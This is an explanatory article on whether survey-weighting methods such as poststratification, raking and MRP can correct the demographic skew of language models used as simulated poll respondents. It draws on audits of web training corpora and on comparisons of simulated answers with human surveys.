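# Correcting population skew when language models stand in for human respondents

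## Simulated respondents and how pollsters correct a skewed sample

A simulated respondent is a language model's answer to a survey or test question, used in place of a person's answer. To estimate what American adults think of a new tax, a researcher can put the question to a model a thousand times in an afternoon, each time describing a different person for it to answer as, and tabulate the results as if a thousand people had replied. This costs very little. But language models are trained on text, much of it from the web, and some groups wrote far more of that text than others. A model's answers may therefore overrepresent the views of the groups that wrote the most.

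Pollsters have long worked on a similar problem. The people who answer surveys do not accurately represent the public, so statisticians have developed methods that weight some answers more than others until the sample resembles the population. Whether those methods can also correct the skew in a language model depends on how they work and on an assumption that is easy to overlook when the respondents are people.

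### Getting survey answers out of a model

The practice began with GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI released in 2020. Such a model computes a probability for every possible next word, given the text so far. After "Can you come", the word "home" is likely and "bananas" is unlikely, while after "Can you eat" the order is reversed. In *Out of One, Many*, Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2022) reasoned that a description of a person at the start of the text should similarly shift the probabilities toward the answers that person would give. They used real participants from the American National Election Studies, a long-running academic survey of US voters, and from a smaller survey about party stereotypes. For each participant, they wrote a persona, a short first-person backstory covering ideology, party, race, sex, income and age, and let GPT-3 complete the answer. They called the result a "silicon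 sample".

In one of their tests, the simulated respondents listed four words that describe Democrats or Republicans. The researchers then showed 2,873 judges lists by people and lists by GPT-3 without saying which was which. The judges thought people had written 61.7% of the human lists and 61.2% of GPT-3's. This is good evidence that GPT-3's lists were plausible, but weaker evidence that simulated respondents reproduce the proportions that polls are meant to measure.

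*Out of One, Many* had more than 1,300 citations by the time *The threat of analytic flexibility in using large language models* (2025) appeared. As of 2026, social scientists use simulated respondents in survey research and in simulations of whole communities, and some AI developers and policy researchers use them to guess what a public would want. Dimock (2026) counts synthetic AI surveys among the year's complications for pollsters in *The 2026 Midterms Will Be Uniquely Difficult for Polls*, an analysis from the Pew Research Center, a nonpartisan US polling organisation.

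Asking for one answer per persona remains the standard procedure. The researcher writes, for instance, that the respondent is a 45-year-old Catholic woman in Ohio who votes Republican, adds the question and its options, and records the option the model chooses. The tally over many personas is the estimate for the population. The researcher can also skip the personas and ask the model what percentage of American adults would choose each option. Or the researcher can ignore the written answer and use the probabilities the model assigns to the options, so a single run yields, say, 0.6 for "approve" and 0.4 for "disapprove".

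Asking a model to answer as one persona at a time gives different results from asking it directly for the percentages. Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, compared the two methods on 100 questions from Pew surveys, using OpenAI's 2024 model gpt-4o. They measured the error as total variation distance, the share of simulated answers that would have to move to a different option to match the human result. The distance was 0.46 with personas and 0.22 with a single request for the percentages. The single request remained closer to the human result even when they modelled the personas on the actual Pew respondents.

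The cause seems to be a lack of variety. When Jang and colleagues asked the same persona the same question 50 times, 57% of the persona-question pairs produced the same answer every time. Real people who share six demographic traits disagree with one another much more. Reading the model's probabilities directly does not necessarily help, because they can be just as lopsided. On some artificial tasks, where the model was instructed to choose between options in fixed proportions such as 70 to 30, its preferred option was about a million times as probable as the runner-up.

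Jang and colleagues link the collapse to instruction tuning, the extra training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. In all three model families where they could compare versions before and after tuning, the tuned version strayed further from the target proportions. The 2020 release of GPT-3 had no such training, so the results in *Out of One, Many* may not hold for today's assistants. For studies that need a separate answer from each persona, Jang and colleagues suggest shuffling the options and varying the question's wording between calls, which cut the distance from the target proportions by 21%.

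Small choices of this kind can decide the outcome. *The threat of analytic flexibility* tested how well many configurations reproduced the correlations in a human dataset. The configurations that most often outperformed a held-out half of the human sample were largely those with little or no demographic information in the prompt. This raises doubts about the method's premise that demographic descriptions are what make a model's answers resemble human ones.

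### How human surveys go wrong

Every survey has a target population, the people whose opinions or abilities the estimate is meant to describe. One way a survey can miss some of them is by drawing its sample from an incomplete list. Pew recruits its standing panel of about 10,000 Americans from a Postal Service file of addresses. Van Green (2026), in *Methodology*, puts that file's coverage at 90% to 98% of the population, which leaves a coverage gap of 2% to 10%. Surveys of people who volunteer online have a larger gap because they leave out everyone who does not use the internet.

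Nonresponse also skews samples. In Pew's survey of November 2026, 89% of the panelists who received an invitation took part, but that figure leaves out everyone lost before the invitations went out. Pew Research Center's *Methodology* (2026) for an August survey gives the rate at each stage. About 12% of people responded to the recruitment survey, 74% of those invited to join the panel agreed, 40% of the joiners were still active, and 92% of the active members invited that month answered. Multiplied together, these rates give an overall response rate of about 3%. Pew Research Center's *Why and how we're weighting surveys for past presidential vote* reports that younger adults, people who stay off the internet and people without a four-year degree are all less likely to answer, and some of these groups lean Republican.

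Measurement error is a different problem, in which the right person gives a wrong answer. People misremember how they voted. Dimock says that when asked whether they will vote, they tend to "report aspirations rather than realities". Online polls also attract bogus respondents, some of them automated. Weighting changes how much a false answer counts but does not correct it.

Weighting is the main remedy for coverage and nonresponse problems. Pollsters first apply a base weight, which undoes any imbalance they created on purpose. For example, a person with half the usual chance of selection counts double. Later steps correct unplanned imbalances.

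### Poststratification

Poststratification divides the target population into cells, which are groups that share a combination of traits, such as women aged 30 to 39 in one province. The pollster averages the answers within each cell and then counts each cell in proportion to its known size:

estimate = Σⱼ (Nⱼ / N) × ȳⱼ

Here Nⱼ is the number of people in cell j of the population, N is the total population, and ȳⱼ is the average answer among the respondents in that cell. The formula does not include the number of respondents in each cell, so a group that responds to polls at twice the rate of another gets no extra weight.

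A hypothetical poll has 1,000 respondents in a country where 65% of adults have no degree. Graduates are more likely to respond, so 600 of the respondents have a degree and only 400 do not. Some policy has the support of 40% of those without a degree and 60% of the graduates. A plain count finds 160 + 360 = 520 supporters, or 52%. Poststratification gives 0.65 × 40% + 0.35 × 60% = 47%, a minority. This is the true figure if the two group averages are right.

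Pollsters can apply the same correction by weighting each person. A respondent without a degree counts for 0.65 / 0.40 = 1.625 people, and a graduate for 0.35 / 0.60, or about 0.58. Uneven weights make the estimate less precise, because it depends more on 400 of the interviews and therefore on who happened to be among them. A common approximation of this loss, the design effect, is 1 plus the squared coefficient of variation of the weights (their standard deviation divided by their mean). In this example it is 1.26, so the 1,000 interviews give about as much precision as 790 from a perfectly balanced sample. Real surveys often lose more precision than this. Pew Research Center's *2026 National Public Opinion Reference Survey Methodology* (2026) reports 5,511 interviews with an effective sample size of 2,994.

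### Raking

Poststratification requires the population count of every cell, which is often unavailable. A statistical office may publish the share of men and the share of graduates but not the share of male graduates in each region. Raking requires only the separate totals. *For Weighting Online Opt-In Samples, What Matters Most?* (Mercer, Lau and Kennedy, 2018) describes how the pollster adjusts the weights until the sexes are in the right proportion, then adjusts them again for education. The second adjustment usually disturbs the balance of the sexes, so the pollster repeats the adjustments until the weighted sample matches all the totals at once.

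An invented sample of 1,000 shows how quickly this settles. The targets are 48% men and 65% without a degree.

| Weighted number of people | Men, no degree | Men, degree | Women, no degree | Women, degree | Men | No degree |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw sample | 250 | 350 | 150 | 250 | 60.0% | 40.0% |
| After matching sex | 200 | 280 | 195 | 325 | 48.0% | 39.5% |
| After matching education | 329 | 162 | 321 | 188 | 49.1% | 65.0% |
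| After matching sex again | 322 | 158 | 328 | 192 | 48.0% | 65.0% |

Raking does not correct the association between traits. If men without a degree are scarcer in the sample than the overall shortages of men and of non-graduates would explain, they remain underrepresented after raking. Pew therefore rakes partly to totals for combinations of traits, such as education by race and sex by age. Its targets for the 2026 reference survey also include region, type of phone, and turnout and vote choice in the 2024 presidential election. Finally, Pew trims the most extreme weights so that no single respondent counts for too much.

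Not all of the targets are as reliable as a census. Pew takes the party balance for its panel from the reference survey, which is itself a weighted sample. Other pollsters use different figures. *Democrats' edge in midterms polling depends on how pollsters weight by party* (2026) compares Pew's numbers with the polling firm Verasight's. Pew counts 10% of adults as independents who lean to neither party, and Verasight counts 16%. As the title suggests, the choice of target changes the headline result.

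### Multilevel regression and poststratification

Dividing the population into finer cells improves the correction but leaves fewer respondents in each. Two sexes, six age groups, five levels of education, four racial groups and 50 states make 12,000 cells. A poll of 1,000 people leaves most of them empty, and an empty cell has no average to put into the formula.

*Poststratification into many categories using hierarchical logistic regression* (Gelman and Little, 1997) replaced the raw cell averages with predictions from a statistical model, which made it possible to use many more cells. This approach became multilevel regression and poststratification, or MRP. The regression treats a person's chance of saying yes as a combination of effects for age, education, state and so on. Even a cell with no respondents gets an estimate, because other people in the sample share its age group, education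 or state.

For a cell with a few respondents, the model uses partial pooling, which averages their answers with the support predicted from the cell's traits. In the simplest version, the cell's own average gets the weight n / (n + k) and the prediction gets the rest. Here n is the number of respondents in the cell, and k depends on how much people differ within cells compared with how much cells differ from one another. Suppose k is 25, the predicted support is 50%, and 75% of the cell's respondents say yes. With four respondents the estimate is about 53%, because three out of four people is weak evidence. With 400 respondents it is about 74%. The multilevel model estimates k from the data.

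Poststratification then proceeds as before, using the predicted averages instead of the raw ones. *Bayesian Multilevel Estimation with Poststratification* (Park, Gelman and Bafumi, 2004) used the method to produce state estimates from national polls for the 1988 and 1992 US presidential elections, then checked them against the state results. MRP is appealing largely because one national survey can yield estimates for places where it reached only a handful of people.

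### What has to hold inside a cell

All three methods assume that, within a cell, the people who answered resemble the people who did not. *Nonprobability Samples for Small Area Estimation* (Kawano, Vedensky and colleagues, 2026) calls the formal version transportability, which means that among people with the same traits, answers have the same distribution in the sample as in the target population.

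Suppose that, in the poll on the policy, the people without a degree who answer are more favourable than those who hang up, so that support among everyone without a degree is 34%, not the 40% the poll found. True support in the population is then about 43%, but poststratification still returns 47%. The raw result was off by nine points. Five of those were composition error, which comes from having the wrong mix of groups, and weighting removed them. The other four are within-cell error, which comes from giving a group answers that its members as a whole would not give, and no weight based on education can remove them.

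Pollsters regularly run into this problem. *Advanced Topics in Weighting* gives the example of turnout studies, which find implausibly many voters. Part of the reason may be that some unmeasured enthusiasm makes people more likely both to vote and to answer surveys. Pollsters can't weight for this enthusiasm because there is no official count of how many people have it.

Pollsters can sometimes make the assumption hold by adding a trait to the cells. From 2016 on, American polls underestimated support for Donald Trump, and Republican voters had become less likely to respond. If Republicans respond less often than Democrats in the same demographic group, demographic weights don't correct the error. Weighting on party or past vote turns it into a composition error and removes it. Pew argued against political weighting for years, but *FAQs about political weighting in polling and its limitations*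 (Kennedy, 2026) explains that falling response rates and the partisan gap in who responds changed the case. *Weighting Polls on Party Affiliation and Past Vote* (Kennedy, 2026) reports that almost 70% of national polls in 2024 used such weights, and that the practice has made polls modestly more accurate. The correction works best when the pattern of nonresponse stays the same from one election to the next, which Pew does not promise.

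How much error weighting removes varies widely from case to case. Morris (2026), in *All polls are models now*, reweighted one pollster's interviews from a Wisconsin primary to match the people who usually vote in such contests, and the error on the margin fell from about 24 points to about 10. Mercer and colleagues found a smaller improvement in a broader test, which compared more than 30,000 interviews with online volunteers against high-quality government and academic benchmarks on 24 questions. The average error was 8.4 percentage points before weighting, a little under 8 with demographic weights, and 6 with the best procedure, which included political variables. The choice of variables mattered far more than the choice of technique. Adding political variables reduced the error by 1.4 points on average, while the most elaborate methods never beat raking by more than 0.3.

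A larger sample did not help either. With raking on demographic and political variables, Mercer and colleagues found an average error of 6.3 points for both 2,000 and 8,000 interviews. The additional volunteers differed from the public in the same ways as the first ones. Kawano and colleagues work through an extreme case, a sample of 3 million from a population of 300 million. If the correlation between being in the sample and giving a certain answer is only 0.005, the sample's estimate is about as accurate as one from 400 people picked at random. Likewise, a large volume of text does not ensure that a language model represents the public accurately if the same kind of selection shaped the text.

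Argyle and colleagues saw the need for a correction from the start, and theirs has the same structure as poststratification. They split a model's overall prediction of how people vote into two factors, the chance of a vote given a backstory and the frequency of each backstory:

P(vote) = Σ over backstories of P(vote | backstory) × P(backstory)

The group frequencies implicit in GPT-3 reflect whoever wrote its training text, so the researchers replaced them with frequencies from a nationally representative survey. This corrects composition error, and they add that it works as long as the model accurately reproduces how each group answers. That is the within-cell assumption again, but it is harder to satisfy here because a model may have learned what a group thinks from text written by people outside it, while respondents in a human poll at least belong to the cell they represent.

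## What audits of web text show about who is missing

A person's opinions reach a language model only after several steps. The person has to be online and write something in public. A crawler, a program that collects web pages, has to find the page, and the developer's filters have to keep it. What the model learned from the page then has to survive post-training, the later stage that includes instruction tuning.

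Each step loses more people from some groups than from others, and the losses multiply, as they do between the stages of Pew's recruitment. If two groups are the same size, but 93% of the first and 32% of the second are online, the first has 2.9 times as many potential writers. If its members also publish twice as much each, and the filters keep 1.5 times as large a share of what they write, the first group supplies nearly nine times as much text as the second.

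### Being online and writing in public

The publishing and filtering rates in that example are hypothetical, but the internet-use rates come from the International Telecommunication Union, a United Nations agency that estimates them every year. ITU (2026) estimates that 93% of people in high-income countries use the internet, compared with 32% in low-income countries. Worldwide, 6.3 billion people (76%) are online and 2 billion are not. Use is higher among men (79%) than women (74%), in cities (82%) than in rural areas (63%), and among people aged 15 to 24 (86%) than everyone else (74%).

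Internet use differs more between regions than between the sexes. ITU's *Almost three-quarters of the population are online* (2025) put the share of people online at 36% in Africa, 70% in the Arab States, 77% in Asia-Pacific, and between 88% and 93% in the Americas, Europe and the Commonwealth of Independent States. That edition also put the share in low-income countries at 23%, nine percentage points below the new figure. ITU revises its earlier estimates each year, so growth may not account for all of the difference.

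Most internet users read far more than they publish, and surveys of those who publish show wider demographic gaps than surveys of internet access. Women make up about 48% of internet users, assuming the world has equal numbers of women and men. *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (2021), by Bender, Gebru and colleagues, cites surveys of Wikipedia editors in which only 8.8% to 15% were women or girls. It also cites a 2016 Pew survey in which 67% of American Reddit users were men and 64% were between 18 and 29. Reddit users also influenced which text from other sites went into GPT-3's training data, because OpenAI chose part of that data by following links they had upvoted. These surveys are old, and they count contributors rather than words, so they provide little evidence of how much each group wrote.

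Some of a country's web text comes from state media rather than its public. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026) is an audit of state media in FineWeb and FineWeb-2, two open training corpora from the AI company Hugging Face. The audit found 991,000 pages from outlets in Serbia, a country of 6.6 million people, and 852,000 from Belarus, which has 9 million. State media account for only 1.0% of the Russian pages and 0.2% of the Chinese ones because those languages have so much other text. Smaller languages have less other text, so the same number of state media pages makes up a larger share.

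AI writes or edits a growing share of web text. For *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026) ran AI detectors on 5.1 million pages from Common Crawl, a large public archive of the web, and corrected for the detectors' error rates. In August 2026, about 24% of pages contained text that AI had generated or edited, and the figure was rising by about 8 percentage points a year. It was 11.6% on the most heavily linked domains and 27.5% on the least linked, which include small businesses, local organisations and personal sites. People who are not journalists, officials or academics are most likely to write on these less-linked sites. A model trained on pages containing AI text learns partly from the output of earlier models, including whatever skew those models had.

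### What the crawlers collect

Common Crawl is a nonprofit that releases a new archive of more than two billion web pages about once a month. A Mozilla Foundation study cited on its website found that at least 64% of 47 language models from 2019 to 2023 had trained on filtered versions of Common Crawl data. The crawler gives priority to sites near the well-linked core of the web and skips sites whose owners ask crawlers to stay away, so its pages are not a random sample of the web.

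Audits usually describe the resulting skew by language, because software can identify a page's language far more easily than its author's age or income. *How Hyper-Datafication Impacts the Sustainability Costs in Frontier AI* (2026) compares each language's share of Common Crawl pages with its share of the world's speakers. The last column of this table gives the ratio of the two.

| Language | Share of pages | Share of speakers | Ratio |
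|---|---|---|---|
| Japanese | 5.6% | 1.5% | 3.7 |
| German | 5.7% | 1.6% | 3.6 |
| English | 42.1% | 18.5% | 2.3 |
| Russian | 6.5% | 3.1% | 2.1 |
| French | 4.4% | 3.8% | 1.2 |
| Spanish | 4.4% | 6.8% | 0.6 |
| Chinese | 5.6% | 14.3% | 0.4 |
| Arabic | 0.7% | 4.1% | 0.2 |

The number of pages per speaker varies even more among smaller languages. *M-GATE* (Burkert, Peljak-Łapińska and Zelený, 2026), a test of models' proficiency in 30 languages, lists Tagalog at 0.010% of pages for about 80 million speakers and Icelandic at 0.038% for 370,000. The larger languages' shares are fairly stable from crawl to crawl. *The Annotation Bottleneck in Persian Text NLP* (2026) gives 40.6% for English and 0.65% for Arabic in a July 2026 archive.

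Language is only a rough guide to who is missing, though. Burkert and colleagues point out that the Philippine internet is largely in English, so a shortage of Tagalog text doesn't necessarily mean that Filipinos are underrepresented. They also warn that the software probably undercounts languages in non-Latin scripts.

The shares also depend on the unit of counting. The web survey firm W3Techs counts websites instead of pages and puts English at 49.6%. *WWW State of Multilingualism* (2026), from OBDILCI, an observatory of linguistic diversity online, puts sites that exist in several languages at 15% of all websites, with an average of five languages each, and at 34% of the million most visited. A count that assigns each of these sites a single language misses the other versions.

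Web addresses provide a cruder check. Common Crawl assigns endings such as .de and .br to continents, and in its 2026 archives Europe has 29.7% of pages, Asia 8.9% and Africa 0.6%. Another 45% have addresses ending in .com or .net, which people anywhere can register, so the true continental shares could be quite different.

Since 2023, site owners have also been changing their robots.txt files, which specify the pages crawlers may collect. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti (2025), in *Web Crawler Restrictions, AI Training Datasets & Political Biases*, collected these files from the million most visited websites. About a tenth of the sites blocked OpenAI's training crawler. Among 3,668 news outlets, 34% blocked it, but the share varied widely with political leaning, from 58% of neutral outlets to 20% of left-leaning and 4% of right-leaning ones.

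The pattern extends beyond news sites. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti studied about 15,000 sites using an existing scale that places each site by the party registration of the Twitter users who shared its links. They found that 18.5% of politically balanced sites blocked OpenAI's crawler, compared with about 7% of strongly partisan sites on either side. Balanced sites now also block Common Crawl's crawler more often than strongly partisan sites do, though the two groups blocked it about equally often in September 2022. The share of FineWeb's text from strongly partisan sites rose from 27.7% in 2020 to 31.0% in 2025. This roughly matches the timing of the change in blocking, but Bouchaud and Ramaciotti do not claim that blocking caused the rise.

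### What filters and post-training keep

Developers discard much of the text they crawl, and two older audits show whose writing is removed most often. Google built the C4 corpus from a single Common Crawl archive in 2019 and dropped every page containing a word from a blocklist of obscene and sexual terms. Dodge, Sap and colleagues, in *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (2021), estimated that the blocklist removed 42% of documents in African American English and 32% in Hispanic-aligned English, but only 6% in white-aligned English. It also removed many harmless pages that mentioned gay and lesbian people.

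Quality filters have subtler effects. OpenAI trained GPT-3's filter to distinguish sources it trusted, such as Wikipedia and books, from ordinary web pages, and favoured the pages that most resembled those sources. In *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?* (2022), Gururangan, Card and colleagues rebuilt this filter, ran it on articles from American high school newspapers, and used each school's location to link the scores to its neighbourhood. Articles from schools in richer, better-educated and more urban areas were more likely to pass.

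Newer filters select directly for educational value. To make FineWeb-Edu, a subset of FineWeb, Hugging Face had a language model score half a million snippets from 0 to 5, then trained a smaller model to score the rest. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti found that about 10% of FineWeb's text since 2022 reaches the required score of 3. A filter like this can favour the writing of people with more schooling without containing any rule about people.

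Post-training adds the influence of another unrepresentative group, the workers who label data and compare a chatbot's replies. *How Hyper-Datafication Impacts the Sustainability Costs in Frontier AI* includes an English-language survey of 134 data workers, 33 of whom had checked user preferences. Only one of the 134 was over 40, and 104 earned less than $300 a month. These workers follow a developer's instructions, so their own opinions do not pass directly into the model. The loss of variety at this stage may matter more. Jang and colleagues found that tuned models stray further from target proportions than untuned ones, so a minority view can be present in the training text and still be missing from the answers.

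### From training text to opinions

An audit can show that some groups wrote little of a corpus, but not that the text changes a model's opinions. That requires an experiment, such as the one Feng, Park and colleagues reported in *From Pretraining Data to Language Models to Downstream Tasks* (2023). They gave copies of two early models, RoBERTa and GPT-2, extra training on left-leaning, centrist or right-leaning text from either news sites or Reddit. Each copy then responded to the 62 statements of the political compass test, which produces an economic and a social score, each between −10 and 10.

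The copies generally shifted toward the politics of the text used for their further training. After training on left-leaning Reddit posts, RoBERTa's social score went from 2.97 (authoritarian) to −3.03 (libertarian). Most of the other shifts were much smaller, and Feng and colleagues concluded that the political leaning a model gets from its original training is hard to change.

This is good evidence that training text can cause political skew, but it is a poor guide to the size of the effect in a current assistant. Both models were tiny by today's standards, and the extra text was concentrated on one political side and added at the end of training. A three-point rise in FineWeb's partisan share is a much weaker change, and it is spread over the whole of training.

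A group's share of the training text can differ from its influence on a model's answers. Giving the model a persona makes some of that text more relevant. If a model was trained on a few thousand pages by Kenyan farmers, those pages might matter little when it answers as an average adult and a great deal when it answers as a Kenyan farmer. Text about a group can also outweigh text by the group, and developers can repeat the sources they value most in training.

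Research on abilities suggests that a model's performance can depend only loosely on how much relevant text it was trained on. Burkert and colleagues found that translation quality rises with the logarithm of a language's share of Common Crawl, with a correlation of 0.86, so a fall from 10% of the pages to 1% lowers quality as much as a fall from 1% to 0.1%. Common Crawl also points to a 2025 paper which found that respecting opt-outs has almost no effect on how much general knowledge a model acquires. Opinions might be more sensitive than knowledge, because the same fact appears on many sites while a group's own account of its views may not.

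### Abilities as well as opinions

The same selection distorts estimates of what people can do. To estimate how many adults can work out a price after two successive discounts, a researcher might give the problem to a thousand simulated respondents. Adults who would get it wrong are scarce in the training text for two reasons. People with little schooling write a smaller share of the web than their share of the population. Published answers are also mostly correct, because teachers, textbook authors and exam boards post solutions, while students' wrong answers on tests are rarely published.

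The two reasons call for different remedies. The shortage of text from people with less schooling is a composition problem that weighting could in principle offset. The shortage of wrong answers creates within-cell error, because the text would overstate what each group knows even if every group wrote in proportion to its size.

Developers deliberately strengthen both effects through filtering and post-training. According to Hugging Face, models trained on FineWeb-Edu do better on tests of knowledge and reasoning than models trained on any other open web corpus. This helps developers who want a capable assistant, but it makes the model a worse stand-in for an average adult.

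Some mistakes do reach the web in large numbers, such as grammatical errors that people publish without noticing. Burkert and colleagues argue that a model trained on such text will accept the errors as normal. They tested more than 50 models on sentences that linguists had written to trick language models. On a scale where 0 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the best score was 0.36, and the models typically failed by accepting a faulty sentence as correct. The scores do not measure how often models make such mistakes in ordinary text, which is not written to trick them.

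Scarce training text can also make a model understate people's abilities. When a simulated respondent fails a question in Tigrinya, which accounts for about 0.001% of Common Crawl's pages, the failure may reflect the model's weak Tigrinya rather than what Tigrinya speakers know. Whether a model overstates or understates people's abilities can therefore depend on the language.

### Why survey weights do not work on a corpus

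A pollster who draws a random sample gives each respondent a base weight equal to one divided by the probability of selecting that person:

wᵢ = 1 / πᵢ

In a survey, someone whose chance of selection, π, is 1 in 10,000 represents 10,000 people. For a piece of web text, π would be the chance that its author was online and wrote it, the crawler collected it, and the filters kept it. Nobody knows that chance for any page. For people who never write in public, π is zero, and no weighting of other people's text can recover what these people would have written.

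Pollsters who use online volunteers do not know the selection probabilities either. They instead use poststratification or raking, which require each respondent's traits and the matching population totals. The totals exist, but web text rarely comes with its author's age, sex or education. Often even the language is unrecorded. *How Hyper-Datafication Impacts the Sustainability Costs in Frontier AI* catalogued 554,300 datasets on Hugging Face's sharing platform and found that only 10% list a language. Auditors therefore use proxies such as the dialect of a page, the neighbourhood of a school, or the political party of the people who share a link. The party proxy describes a site's readers, who may differ from its writers.

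A corpus also has no clear unit to weight. A poll has one interview per person, while a corpus may hold a million words from one blogger, a hundred copies of one press release, and a page that a dozen people edited.

Poststratification works on the web when the target population consists of pages. Visokay and colleagues deliberately oversampled heavily linked domains, then corrected for it. Their cells combined a page's language, its length, the link rank of its domain and the type of web address, and they knew how many eligible pages each cell contained. They could therefore produce an estimate for all the eligible pages in the archive, but not for the world's people, because none of those traits describes a page's author.

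Bouchaud and Ramaciotti suggest that developers adjust how they sample websites to offset the uneven blocking of crawlers. This might roughly restore the mix of sites from before the blocking began, but that mix never matched the public either.

Researchers can weight simulated respondents more easily than the text a model was trained on, because they assign each respondent's traits in the persona. Weighting can give a simulated sample the right number of women over 60 without a degree, but the model still lacks the text that such women never wrote.

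## How simulated answers compare with human surveys

Researchers can choose how many women over 60 a simulated sample contains, but they have to check whether those simulated women answer as real ones would. They usually do this by giving the model questions from an existing human survey and comparing the two sets of answers. The result depends on which answers they compare. A model can come within two points of a national figure and still miss one group's figure by 30. It can also match a group's average while leaving out most of the disagreement among its members.

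### The early comparisons

Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues published the first large comparison of this kind in 2023, in *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*. Their paper introduced OpinionQA, a set of 1,498 multiple-choice questions from Pew's surveys of American adults. They put the questions to nine models from OpenAI and AI21 Labs, recorded the probability each model assigned to each option, and compared these probabilities with the answers of the whole survey sample and of 60 demographic groups.

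Most of the questions have options in a natural order, such as "a great deal" to "not at all". The researchers therefore used a measure that takes account of how far apart the options are:

alignment = average over questions of 1 − W / (N − 1)

N is the number of options. W, the Wasserstein distance, is the smallest average number of steps the model's answers would have to move along the scale to match the human ones. Suppose a model always chooses "agree" on a four-point scale from "strongly agree" to "strongly disagree". If half the public agrees and half strongly agrees, half of the model's answers have to move one step, so W is 0.5 and the alignment is 0.83. If half the public agrees and half strongly disagrees, half of the model's answers have to move two steps, so W is 1 and the alignment falls to 0.67. Total variation distance, the measure Jang and colleagues used, would be 0.5 in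 both cases.

Santurkar and colleagues found that language models' answers differed from those of American demographic groups about as much as Democrats' and Republicans' answers on climate change differ from each other. The untuned models came closest to moderates, people with lower incomes, and Protestants and Catholics. OpenAI's instruction-tuned models came closest to liberals and to people with more education and higher incomes. Tuning also reduced the variety of the answers, so much that one tuned model gave Joe Biden an approval rating above 99%. People over 65 and widowed people were among the groups the models matched poorly. The match improved somewhat when the researchers told a model which group to answer as, but the models still matched some groups better than others.

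Durmus, Nguyen and colleagues extended the comparison to other countries in *Towards Measuring the Representation of Subjective Global Opinions in Language Models* (2023). Their dataset, GlobalOpinionQA, has 2,556 questions from Pew's international surveys and the World Values Survey, a long-running academic study of values in dozens of countries. They tested a post-trained Anthropic model and scored how closely its answers matched people's as 1 minus the Jensen-Shannon distance. This distance is 0 when two sets of answers have the same proportions and 1 when they have no option in common. It ignores the order of the options.

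Without further instructions, the model's answers came closest to those of the United States, Canada, Australia and some European and South American countries. Asking it to answer as someone from a given country moved its answers toward that country's, though some of these answers seemed to rest on stereotypes. Translating the question into the country's language did not reliably do the same.

Political scientists tested the persona method on ChatGPT in 2023. They built personas from 7,530 participants in the 2016 and 2020 American National Election Studies, including each person's party and ideology, and asked ChatGPT to answer as each persona, rating social and political groups from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm). The average ratings put the groups in roughly the right order and all fell within one standard deviation of the human averages, though that is a loose test when people's ratings vary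 so widely. When the researchers split the sample by party and race, some averages were off by 10 to 20 points, and simulated partisans were generally more hostile to the other side than real ones.

The researchers also ran the same regressions on the human and the simulated ratings, because social scientists often care more about which traits go with an opinion than about its average. Nearly half of the coefficients (48%) differed significantly between the two. About a third of those had the opposite sign, so a trait that went with warmer feelings among people went with cooler feelings in the simulation. The simulated ratings also varied too little, so someone who used them to plan a study of partisan hostility would have concluded that 33 interviews were enough, when the estimate from the human data was about 300. When the researchers repeated a prompt three months later, the answers had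 changed because OpenAI had updated the model.

Shor, Kennedy and Austin (2026), in *Inference, Memory, or Stereotypes?*, observe that later work has generally cited this ChatGPT test as an example of how well models reproduce toplines. That description is fair for one of the test's results but misleading for the rest.

### National estimates from newer models

Pew, whose surveys supplied the questions for OpinionQA, published its own test on 30 September 2026. It used digital twins, personas built from the records of particular real people and usually more detailed than a short list of demographic traits. *Silicon Samples and Synthetic Surveys* (Smith et al., 2026) reports that the twins estimated the public mood poorly, with especially large errors for Republicans and Black adults. A chapter of the same report, *AI survey samples poorly replicate human public opinion*, adds that the simulated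 respondents exaggerated the differences between demographic groups and made some answers look nearly universal.

These two distortions can easily occur together. If 70% of one party and 40% of the other support a policy, a model that gives each partisan the typical answer for their party might report 95% and 10%. Support in the first party looks almost unanimous, and the gap between the parties grows from 30 points to 85.

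The polling firm Verasight began a similar series of tests in 2025. FlowingData's *Real polling asks real people unlike synthetic sampling* (2025) quotes the main results of the first test. Depending on the model, the simulated results differed from the human figures by 4 to 23 percentage points on approval of Donald Trump and on which party people planned to vote for in congressional elections. The best model overstated disapproval of Trump and almost never answered "don't know", which about 3% of people chose.

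Even that model, with an overall error of four points, had much larger errors for subgroups. The average error for the main demographic groups was about 8 points, and for Black respondents it reached 15 on disapproval of Trump. Verasight's later *Synthetic Sampling Report IV* puts the average subgroup error in the same results at 10 points and the error for the smallest groups at up to 30. If a group makes up 2% of the population, a 30-point error in its answers moves the national figure by only 0.6 points. Errors in opposite directions also cancel, so a model that makes Democrats too hostile to Trump and Republicans too friendly can still produce an accurate national average.

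Simulated toplines may also be accurate only for familiar questions. *Can AI "digital twins" replace human respondents?* (Morris, Leff and Enns) describes four experiments with methods popular in the industry. One system differed from a real poll by 2.1 points on approval of Trump and 1.8 on the congressional vote, but by as much as 12.8 points on newer or less prominent questions. Newer models, combinations of models and live news did not help, and some made the answers worse.

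Adding simulated respondents made almost no difference either. When Morris and colleagues increased the number of personas from 500 to 5,000, the average error fell only from 6.8 points to 6.7. Mercer and colleagues had found the same with human volunteers. In both cases, a larger sample makes the estimate more precise but doesn't correct its bias.

Pew and Verasight both survey real people, and Verasight sells its surveys, so neither is disinterested. The companies that develop simulated respondents have the opposite interest. *Answering the persona, not the person* (Suchecki and Florès, 2026) describes a test by PyMC Labs and Colgate-Palmolive on 57 surveys about personal-care products, with 9,300 human responses. The companies' method had the model answer in free text and then converted the text into a rating. It ranked the products by how likely people were to buy them, with about 90%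 of the reliability people achieve when they answer the same survey twice.

This result is compatible with the poor results on opinion polls because ranking is an easier task. If a model overstates interest in every product by 15 points, it still ranks the products correctly. In an opinion poll, the same error could show majority support for a law that most people don't support.

### Wrong averages for groups

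Poststratification requires an accurate average for each cell, so errors for groups matter more than errors in the overall average. *When LLMs Speak for Groups* (Ratto, 2026) compares answers from three leading models with ten high-quality surveys from the United States and Canada. The surveys covered health, employment, crime, politics, technology, education and values, and the groups were defined by sex, age, education, race or ethnicity, income and employment.

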